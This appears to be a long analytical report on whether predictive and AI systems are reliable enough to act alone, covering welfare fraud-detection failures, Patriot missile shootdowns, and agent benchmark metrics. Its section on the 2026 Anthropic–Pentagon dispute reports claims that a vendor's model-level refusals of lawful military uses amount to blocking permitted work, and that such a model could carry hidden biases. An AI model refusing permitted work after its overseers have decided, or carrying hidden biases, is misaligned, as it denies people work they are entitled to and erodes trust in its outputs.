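When a benefits agency acts on a wrong inference, most of the loss falls on the claimant, who may have no savings and may not know why the payment stopped. Zillow, by contrast, lost its own money when its price forecasts failed. Official reviews and inquiries allow a comparison of four cases: Michigan's unemployment insurance system, Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair, and a British check on Child Benefit that began in 2025.

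Only the Dutch agency used machine learning. The Michigan and Australian systems mainly applied fixed rules to matched records, and the lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, says Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". The British check also relied on data matching. But all four agencies were making predictions, because they inferred a missing fact from the data they had and then acted on the result.

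### What each agency inferred

Michigan's unemployment agency switched to the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state was short of money after the 2008 crisis, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. In March 2011 the governor signed a law that cut unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and funded software to detect fraud, as Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* recounts.

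MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depend on earnings in each week, so the agency often spread the quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a warehouse worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging makes it appear that the worker also earned $500 in each week of unemployment. When MiDAS detected a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without any staff member looking at the case. Government Technology reported that some of the cases went back as far as 2007.

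Robodebt made the same mistake with annual income. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Department of Human Services divided a person's annual income from tax records equally among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported.

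Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and spends January to June on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging their income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Say the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 (the real rules were more complicated). The person was entitled to A$600 and received it. The averaged income would reduce that entitlement to A$200, creating a false overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,200 in total.

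Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, wrote a report on the subject for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that finished in 2023. He explains in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely among casual workers and students. He adds that since 1980 Australia had changed its social security law more than 20 times to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. Government policy had therefore encouraged the pattern of earnings for which averaging produces errors.

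The department could still reasonably have used mismatches between tax records and reported income to decide whom to ask for payslips. If someone on benefits all year reported earning A$15,000 and the tax office recorded A$26,000, at least one of the figures needed explaining.

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, began using a risk-classification model in 2013. The model, trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, gave each new application a risk score. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores. The model's inputs included income and, until 2018, whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

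HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it but don't always tell HMRC, which may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In August 2025 HMRC began using Home Office travel records on a large scale to find parents who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

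The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the gaps in those records. Airlines supply the data before departure, so the records include people who cancelled or missed their flight. The matching also covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. The same happened to people from Northern Ireland who came back through Ireland and across the land border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child* reported that the records showed one mother taking a flight when she was in hospital with sepsis and had never checked in.

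### The burden of proof

In all four cases, the agency required claimants to show that they did not owe it money, although an authority would normally have to show that a debt exists.

People accused of fraud in Michigan had 30 days to contest the finding. After that, the state could take up to four times the disputed sum from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan Public reported that the state's Auditor General found many people had never received notice of the accusation. In Australia, people who received Robodebt notices had to produce evidence of what they had earned in particular fortnights. The Royal Commission, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, called it unreasonable to expect this for periods up to five years earlier, when people had been given no reason to keep the evidence. Dutch parents had to document that they had paid their full share of childcare costs.

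HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry and gave parents a month to prove that they lived in the UK. Parents who had travelled to a European Economic Area country received a 14-page letter with 73 questions. HMRC wanted the letter to cover people who keep their entitlement abroad under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but sent it to all of these parents, whatever their nationality. It had not tested the letter first.

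Asking claimants for evidence can be fair. A parent can often find a payslip more easily than HMRC can establish where the parent lives, and HMRC argued that questioning a small group was less of a burden than asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically. But fairness depends heavily on whether payments continue during the check, how old the evidence is, and what the agency concludes when a claimant doesn't reply.

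If the agency treats silence as an admission, it will also overestimate how reliable its system is. Suppose the system flags 1,000 people, of whom 200 were overpaid. If 60 per cent of the other 800 prove they were not overpaid, the agency will still count the remaining 320 as overpaid, along with the 200. It will record 520 confirmed cases and a success rate of 52 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

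### How often the agencies were wrong

The clearest error rate comes from Michigan's own review. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state re-examined 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided automatically and found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong, which is a precision of 7 per cent. Under the threshold rule, automatic action at that precision makes sense only if catching a real fraud does more than about 13 times as much good as a wrongful accusation does harm.

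The 93 per cent covers only the automatic fraud cases, though people often apply it to all 53,633 that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) counted. Staff had some involvement in roughly 28,000 of those cases. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that reviewers had examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and overturned 47.5 per cent. Averaged quarterly wages played a part in 72 per cent of those reversals. If the remaining cases with staff involvement had the same error rate, the state wrongly accused about 34,000 people across both groups, or two-thirds of the total. A reversal doesn't prove that the person was owed every dollar, because fraud requires intent and some people will have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

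The staff's lower error rate is some evidence that their involvement helped, though the cases decided automatically may have been different to begin with. The staff were still wrong nearly half the time.

Robodebt has no comparable error rate. The Royal Commission found that its results were frequently inaccurate, and the government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging because the method was unlawful. Some of the people whose debts were cancelled had probably been overpaid, but nobody recalculated each case to find out how many. There is no clear error rate for the model in the Dutch affair either. The authorities have recognised tens of thousands of families as victims, but officials had picked many of them without using the model.

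HMRC's figures are the most detailed, and they changed a good deal as cases closed. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee by letter that HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the 23,800 cases by late July 2026 and confirmed that 14,400 of the parents (61 per cent) were eligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible (90 per cent). At the end of December, only 8 per cent of closed cases had been ineligible, which made the check look much worse than it later proved. Eligible parents had generally confirmed their eligibility first, and HMRC closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February.

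Even the later figure is uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't respond, so its count of ineligible parents probably includes some who were eligible but never sent the evidence. The count may also miss some ineligible parents, because HMRC let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents once the problems emerged, and some may not have told the truth.

HMRC had tested its check in a pilot, which seemed to go well. In 2024 it sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and suspended payments to 3,656 of them. It found that 61 per cent of those were ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit checks, but it had wrongly suspended payments to the other 39 per cent, or 1,411 families. HMRC judged the pilot mainly by how many ineligible claims it had found, and estimated that the full programme would bring in £14 for every £1 it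 cost.

HMRC then changed the process before expanding it. In the pilot, experienced staff had checked payroll records for signs of a current British job before opening an enquiry, and removed about one match in eight. Those staff weren't available in time for the expansion, and HMRC thought the check was too difficult for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. The travel records also now went back five years instead of 12 months, a change nobody at HMRC had planned or noticed. This made parents more likely to face questions about an absence that ended before their child was born.

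The missing payroll check explains only part of the difference in results. HMRC cleared 5,327 parents when it brought back a simpler version of the check. Excluding those parents, about half of the suspensions would still have been wrong, compared with 39 per cent in the pilot. The longer search period and easier telephone confirmations may account for the rest, but the National Audit Office warns that the two stages are hard to compare. In any case, the launch was premature because the pilot had tested a different process and HMRC lacked adequate evidence for the one it launched.

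### Correction and redress

| | When it operated in this form | Redress |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | October 2013 to August 2015 | $20 million settlement, finally approved in 2024 |
| Robodebt | 2015 to 2019 | Refunds and cancelled debts; A$112 million in 2022; a further A$475 million approved in 2026 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Model from 2013; harsh repayment rule until 2019 | At least €30,000 for each recognised family, under a scheme announced in 2020 |
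| HMRC Child Benefit | August to October 2025 | Backdated payments; £3,200 in compensation, shared by 51 people |

Robodebt shows how long redress can take. Lawyers reopened the first settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 450,000 people were affected, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, and the roughly 125,000 who registered will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, nearly nine years after income averaging stopped, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Money can't repair all of the harm. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices.

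The government had many chances to stop the scheme sooner. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out, but the scheme continued. It paused in January 2017 after public criticism. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

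HMRC reacted much faster, within two to four weeks of the problems appearing. But it had also expanded quickly, opening about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and 22,000 in the next seven. Since parents had a month to reply, most of the later suspensions happened before HMRC could have learned much from the earlier ones. It opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October alone, after it knew about the problems.

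HMRC also had no direct measure of how claimants were faring. It tracked ineligible claims and money saved, but it still can't say how long the average eligible family waited for payments to resume. Total complaints about Child Benefit checks didn't rise, and the warning came instead from a surge in telephone calls, followed by press reports and questions from members of parliament.

### Were these failures of prediction?

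Many people blame law and politics instead. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, says that people's judgment about the machine's limits failed, rather than the machine. The history of Robodebt strongly supports this view. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The proposal sent to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing it.

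Governments had a financial reason not to examine these systems too closely. Robodebt was a budget measure meant to recover overpayments, though AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) put its cost to the government at A$565 million, even before the second settlement. In Michigan, the fund that collected penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. An agency can easily take rising income from fraud penalties as a sign that the software works.

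The Dutch childcare benefit case is the strongest evidence that accurate predictions alone would not have prevented the harm. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 a year and the benefit covered €10,000. If the parents could document paying only €1,500 of their €2,000 share, the tax authority could demand the entire €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. A perfectly accurate model would still have led officials to such families, who would have had to repay just as much. Many families also got into trouble without a high risk score. In 2014, a fraud team stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because it suspected the childminding agency they used.

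Law and policy probably caused more of the harm than the model did. But the model affected who faced those rules, and its use of citizenship made non-citizens more likely to face them.

The legal explanation is less convincing for averaging. The Australian parliament could have passed a law allowing it, and the debts would then have been lawful but no more accurate. If the department had known what each person earned in each fortnight, the same officials under the same political pressure would have had no false debts to collect. A more sophisticated model wouldn't have solved this either, because an annual total of A$26,000 is consistent with a steady job, six months' work or one very good month. The department needed different data. (Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday.)

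HMRC's case also suggests that bad faith and illegality don't explain every failure. HMRC had a legal basis for using the travel data, and auditors describe poor oversight rather than deceit. HMRC told them that staff made every suspension and that it used no automated decision-making. Yet most of the families whose payments were suspended were eligible. Staff who suspend payments by hand may have no better evidence than the computer match, and the same problem arises when officials approve a machine's findings.

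The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that outside experts can check them, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them. Publication would probably have exposed Robodebt early, since anyone who had done casual work could see the problem with dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly pay. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

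What an agency does with a prediction matters as much as the prediction itself. HMRC restarted its check in March 2026 with the payroll check restored and ferry and rail journeys included in the data, starting with only 50 new cases a week. Almost half of the first 650 or so cases to close were ineligible, so the system was still wrong about slightly more than half of them. But HMRC now gives parents at least a month to reply before it suspends payments, so a wrong match usually leads to some paperwork instead of stopping a family's money as it did before.

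HMRC is still under pressure to find savings. Marks writes that it expects to save less than the £350 million it originally forecast, and that one proposal for making up the difference is to search a longer period for people who have left. HMRC promises safeguards, including one against opening enquiries about absences that ended before the claim began. Even with these safeguards, the longer search would change the process, and a pilot that looked back only 12 months can't show how well the new version would work.

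## Are AI systems reliable enough to choose military targets?

Armed forces have relied on automatic systems for decades for the narrow job of shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for a person to respond. There is little public evidence that any system can reliably choose targets across a whole battlefield. As with welfare payments, it is easy to write an order such as "if this is an enemy missile launcher, destroy it", but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong building.

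### Why military data are poor

Goldfarb and Lindsay use targeting as an example of a task that combines clear judgment with poor data. Real training data is scarce. An air-defence crew may serve for years without seeing an enemy missile, whereas a large bank sees fraud every day, so developers of military systems depend heavily on exercises, simulations and peacetime pictures of equipment. The labels are also doubtful, because an army often can't send anyone to check who was in a building it hit, and it learns even less about the buildings it decided not to hit.

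Enemies also try to make the data misleading by putting out inflatable tanks, hiding the real ones and imitating friendly radio signals. One successful attack may destroy an air-defence battery before its software can be updated, whereas a bank can usually survive a bad week while it updates its fraud detector.

Data from past wars may not help much either. If a model learned to recognise tanks in the Iraqi desert, the vehicles, weather and camouflage would all be different in a European winter, and both sides change their equipment during the fighting.

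### Parnas's argument against missile defence

Computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the Strategic Defense Initiative's computing panel and set out his objections in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He argued mainly from the nature of the task, so readers can check whether most of his premises also hold for systems that learn from data.

Parnas's starting point was that nobody knew the requirements, because the Soviet Union would decide what its missiles and decoys looked like. With machine learning, nobody has to write down what a missile looks like, but someone still has to choose the training examples, which means making the same guess about what the enemy will use.

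The software would also depend on sensors, computers and weapons exchanging data over links that the enemy might jam or destroy, so designers couldn't know which parts would still be working during an attack. Any system that combines data from many places still has this problem. A drone that carries its own camera and computer depends less on such links, which is one reason armies want autonomous weapons.

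Another premise was that the computing had to be finished by strict deadlines, even though the amount of computing depended on how many objects the enemy launched. Faster processors have weakened this premise more than any other.

Only some of today's weapons are impossible to test realistically. Small drones in a long war get something close to a realistic test every day, and their makers can learn from thousands of flights. Missile shields and systems meant for the first hour of a war between major powers get no such test.

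There would also be no time for repairs during the battle. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers after a US Army Patriot air-defence battery failed to engage it. The US General Accounting Office (1992) traced the failure to a small timing error that grew the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and the error made it search for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. The Gulf War lasted weeks, so the repair could still protect other people, but a repair the next day would be too late in the short nuclear war that Parnas was considering.

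Parnas concluded that nobody could have good reason to trust the shield the first and probably only time it was needed. He didn't expect the AI of his day to help, because its programmers found their rules by trial and error and couldn't easily predict what the finished program would do. Modern systems recognise objects far better, but their developers still can't tell by inspecting a neural network how it will handle an input unlike its training data. They therefore depend on testing even more than Parnas's colleagues did.

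The Eastport Study Group, another panel advising the programme, replied in 1985 that the software was feasible if the battle stations worked mostly independently. Engineers could then test each station separately, and a failure in one wouldn't disable the others. This design handles random faults well but is weaker against deception, because a decoy that fools one station will fool every station running the same software.

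### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes its history, drawing on more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

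Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a radar track is easier to misclassify. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In 1991 they needed it against Scud missiles, which came too fast for step-by-step human control. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came away very confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble.

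On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, thought the classification criteria were too broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

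Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch, so, as Hawley explains, they put the launchers on standby but kept the system in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F-18, whose pilot was killed.

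The inquiries disagreed about how much to blame individuals. A US Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. In its 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also focused more on the system. It said that the system was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more control.

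According to the board's figures, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each sortie counts as one case, a crude measure, the system correctly left alone more than 99.99 per cent of friendly flights. Even with so low an error rate, two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

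A defender could argue that the Patriot was reliable enough if the only alternative to firing immediately was not firing at all. Suppose an incoming missile would kill 100 people and a mistaken shot would kill two. By the threshold rule, the battery should then fire whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 2 per cent. But the crew could also have waited, and the British board found that the system would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The alternative was therefore a slower Patriot with better information, which is a harder standard to beat than having no missile defence.

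Restricting Patriot was also risky. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the restriction largely took Patriot out of the war. Hawley says it was lucky that there were no more missiles to shoot down.

### The Air Force targeting experiment

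Engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules, but in December 2021 the US Air Force disclosed an experiment with a system that learned from images. Major General Daniel Simpson described the experiment at a public event, and Patrick Tucker reported his remarks in Defense One.

The system was meant to find surface-to-surface missiles. Its training data came from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the system was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its own confidence implied 90 per cent accuracy. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

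This is a distribution shift combined with very poor calibration. The misplaced confidence is more dangerous than the low accuracy, because a system that reported 25 per cent confidence could have referred the cases to an analyst. If this system had been allowed to act alone above 85 per cent confidence, it would have acted on many wrong identifications.

Simpson's remarks are weak evidence about AI targeting in general. He gave no sample size, and the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account doesn't show which change hurt performance most. Developers could add overhead images to the training data, and image recognition has improved a lot since 2021. But the changes were mild by military standards. Nobody was trying to hide the missiles, and the Air Force could have predicted that some images would come from above.

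### The case for autonomy

Speed is the best argument for letting a machine choose targets. A ship under attack by several fast missiles may have only seconds to respond, and its crew may be killed before they can approve every shot. Identifying these missiles is also easier than most targeting predictions, because few harmless objects fly towards a warship just above the waves at the speed of sound. A machine can therefore be fairly reliable at this task even if it can't tell a soldier from a farmer.

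Jamming is a newer reason to automate drones, because an enemy can stop a remotely piloted drone by blocking its radio link. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. But a person usually picks the target before the software takes over for the last part of the flight, so these figures don't measure how often the right target is chosen.

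People also make terrible mistakes. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistaken containers of water for explosives.

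A machine might well have avoided the first mistake, because the correct data were already in the computer and frightened people misread them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin also argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a soldier would feel forced to shoot. It's much less clear that a machine would have done better in Kabul. It would have had the same video of a man loading containers into a car, and its training labels might have come from analysts with the same suspicions.

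To find out whether a machine chooses targets better than people do, an army has to test both on the same cases, including cases where the right choice is not to attack.

### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. OpenAI published part of its Pentagon contract in February 2026, and that part cites the directive.

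Such weapons must go through rigorous hardware and software checks, then show in realistic trials that they work as expected against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and must either stop or get input from an operator if it can't. If the system later changes, for example through further machine learning, it must be tested again. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before anyone uses them.

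These are close to the right tests, and they address Parnas's objection as far as any policy can. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean a person must approve each shot. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The review also doesn't apply to supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attack, which roughly describes Patriot.

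Hawley's experience is a reason to be cautious about such wording. Patriot operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control". He says nobody clearly defined the term, and that in practice people treated the requirement as met if someone was sitting at the controls.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the reliability of AI weapons became part of a legal dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how their relationship broke down.

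In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It objected to surveillance largely because existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. It objected to autonomous warfare because it believed Claude could not yet do the task reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be.

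Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated this publicly on 26 February 2026, writing that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The statement included no error rates.

The Pentagon's main objection was to a supplier setting limits on lawful military operations. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Amodei on 24 February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception.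 If that's accurate, a commander would have good reason to object, because no one can plan an operation around a tool whose supplier might refuse permission partway through. Thayer (2026) also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations.

Anthropic refused the demand. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

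On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic wasn't an adversary in that sense. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

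The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Rao, and Judge Henderson dissented. As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, this case concerned a broader law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation even if Anthropic's motives were good. It accepted that Lin's conclusions were reasonable under the narrower law.

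The appeals court gave less weight to Anthropic's inability to access a deployed model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber", so Anthropic could shape Claude's behaviour through each new version. Judge Henderson thought the law covered only subversive or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government treat any contractor as a security threat for openly enforcing terms the government disliked.

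On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

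Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. The prohibitions he describes are broader than the two restrictions in the California court's account of the negotiations.

### Who should decide whether a weapon is ready

The cases were about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, so neither court had to decide whether Claude could choose targets reliably. Even if an elected government should be free to decide how to use Claude without limits from Anthropic, Anthropic could still be right about Claude's reliability, and the Pentagon could still decide wrongly.

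Anthropic has the better argument on reliability, even without published error rates. A developer's doubts about its own product are a reason to demand more evidence before giving that product authority to kill. The lack of concerns from other vendors is not evidence that their models are reliable. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Michael warned in his memorandum justifying the designation that such a model could contain hidden biases and degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. If those worries are sound, they are also reasons not to let a rival's model choose targets.

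The Pentagon's case is stronger on who should decide, because the department answers to elected officials, knows the conditions of use, and can weigh a weapon's errors against the danger of going without it. Anthropic can't see the prompts the Pentagon gives Claude or how it uses the answers. A supplier's rule also applies only to that supplier's products, so the Pentagon can avoid it by buying from someone else. But Anthropic knows more about how Claude was trained and where it tends to fail, and the Pentagon loses easy access to that knowledge if it excludes the company.

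A contract for "any lawful use" doesn't settle whether a weapon is ready, because the laws of war forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians but don't specify how often a machine may be wrong. The remaining safeguard is the testing required by Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy, which it can change. According to the California court, the department and outside cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before operational use, partly by comparing its answers to realistic prompts with human answers. For a weapon, the evaluation would also need to include opponents trying to fool the model.

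## Are AI agents reliable enough to work unsupervised, and why do firms deploy them anyway?

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In early 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a programmer 12 hours. The margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Developers have released several stronger models since.

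A firm that wants an agent to work unsupervised also needs to know how often the agent fails at tasks it can do, and how much harm each failure does. A programmer whose agent fails can run it again and lose a few minutes, but a customer may not realize that an agent was wrong to refuse them a refund. On current evidence, agents are reliable enough to work alone on many tasks where software can check the result and mistakes are easy to undo. There is much less evidence that they are reliable enough for other work.

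### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent attempts the same task k times, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
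|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 94 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 99.99 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 98 per cent | almost 100 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | almost 100 per cent | 99.6 per cent |

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a mathematician looking for a proof, because one correct proof is enough and a proof checker can reject the wrong ones. A firm that runs the same payroll job every week needs every run to be correct, so pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is the more useful measure.

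Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in pass^4, the chance of completing a task correctly in all of four attempts. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth has an average of 90 per cent and a pass^4 of 90 per cent. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on every attempt at any task has the same average but a pass^4 of 66 per cent. Both will mishandle about 1,000 of 10,000 one-off requests. But the firm can find out what kind of task the first agent fails at and give those tasks to staff, while the second agent's failures could occur on any task, including one it did correctly yesterday.

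*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in families of four, and a model passes a family on the strict measure only if it is right four times out of four, across repeated runs and closely related prompts. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent on the strict measure.

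Most of that fall would be expected from the single-try score alone, because four independent attempts with a 97 per cent chance each would all succeed about 89 per cent of the time. A small error rate quickly becomes a large one when a process needs several correct answers. The weaker models had a far bigger problem, and for one of the 18 the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

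Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so models would presumably do better on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, which matters much more to a firm whose agent reads photographs of damaged goods than to one whose agent reads invoices as text. The test also covers single answers, whereas an agent takes many steps and its errors can compound.

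### Has reliability improved as fast as ability?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, running each task five times. One set of 165 tasks required browsing the web and working with files. The other simulated an airline's customer service desk, where the agent could issue refunds and change bookings. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked each agent after it finished how confident it was.

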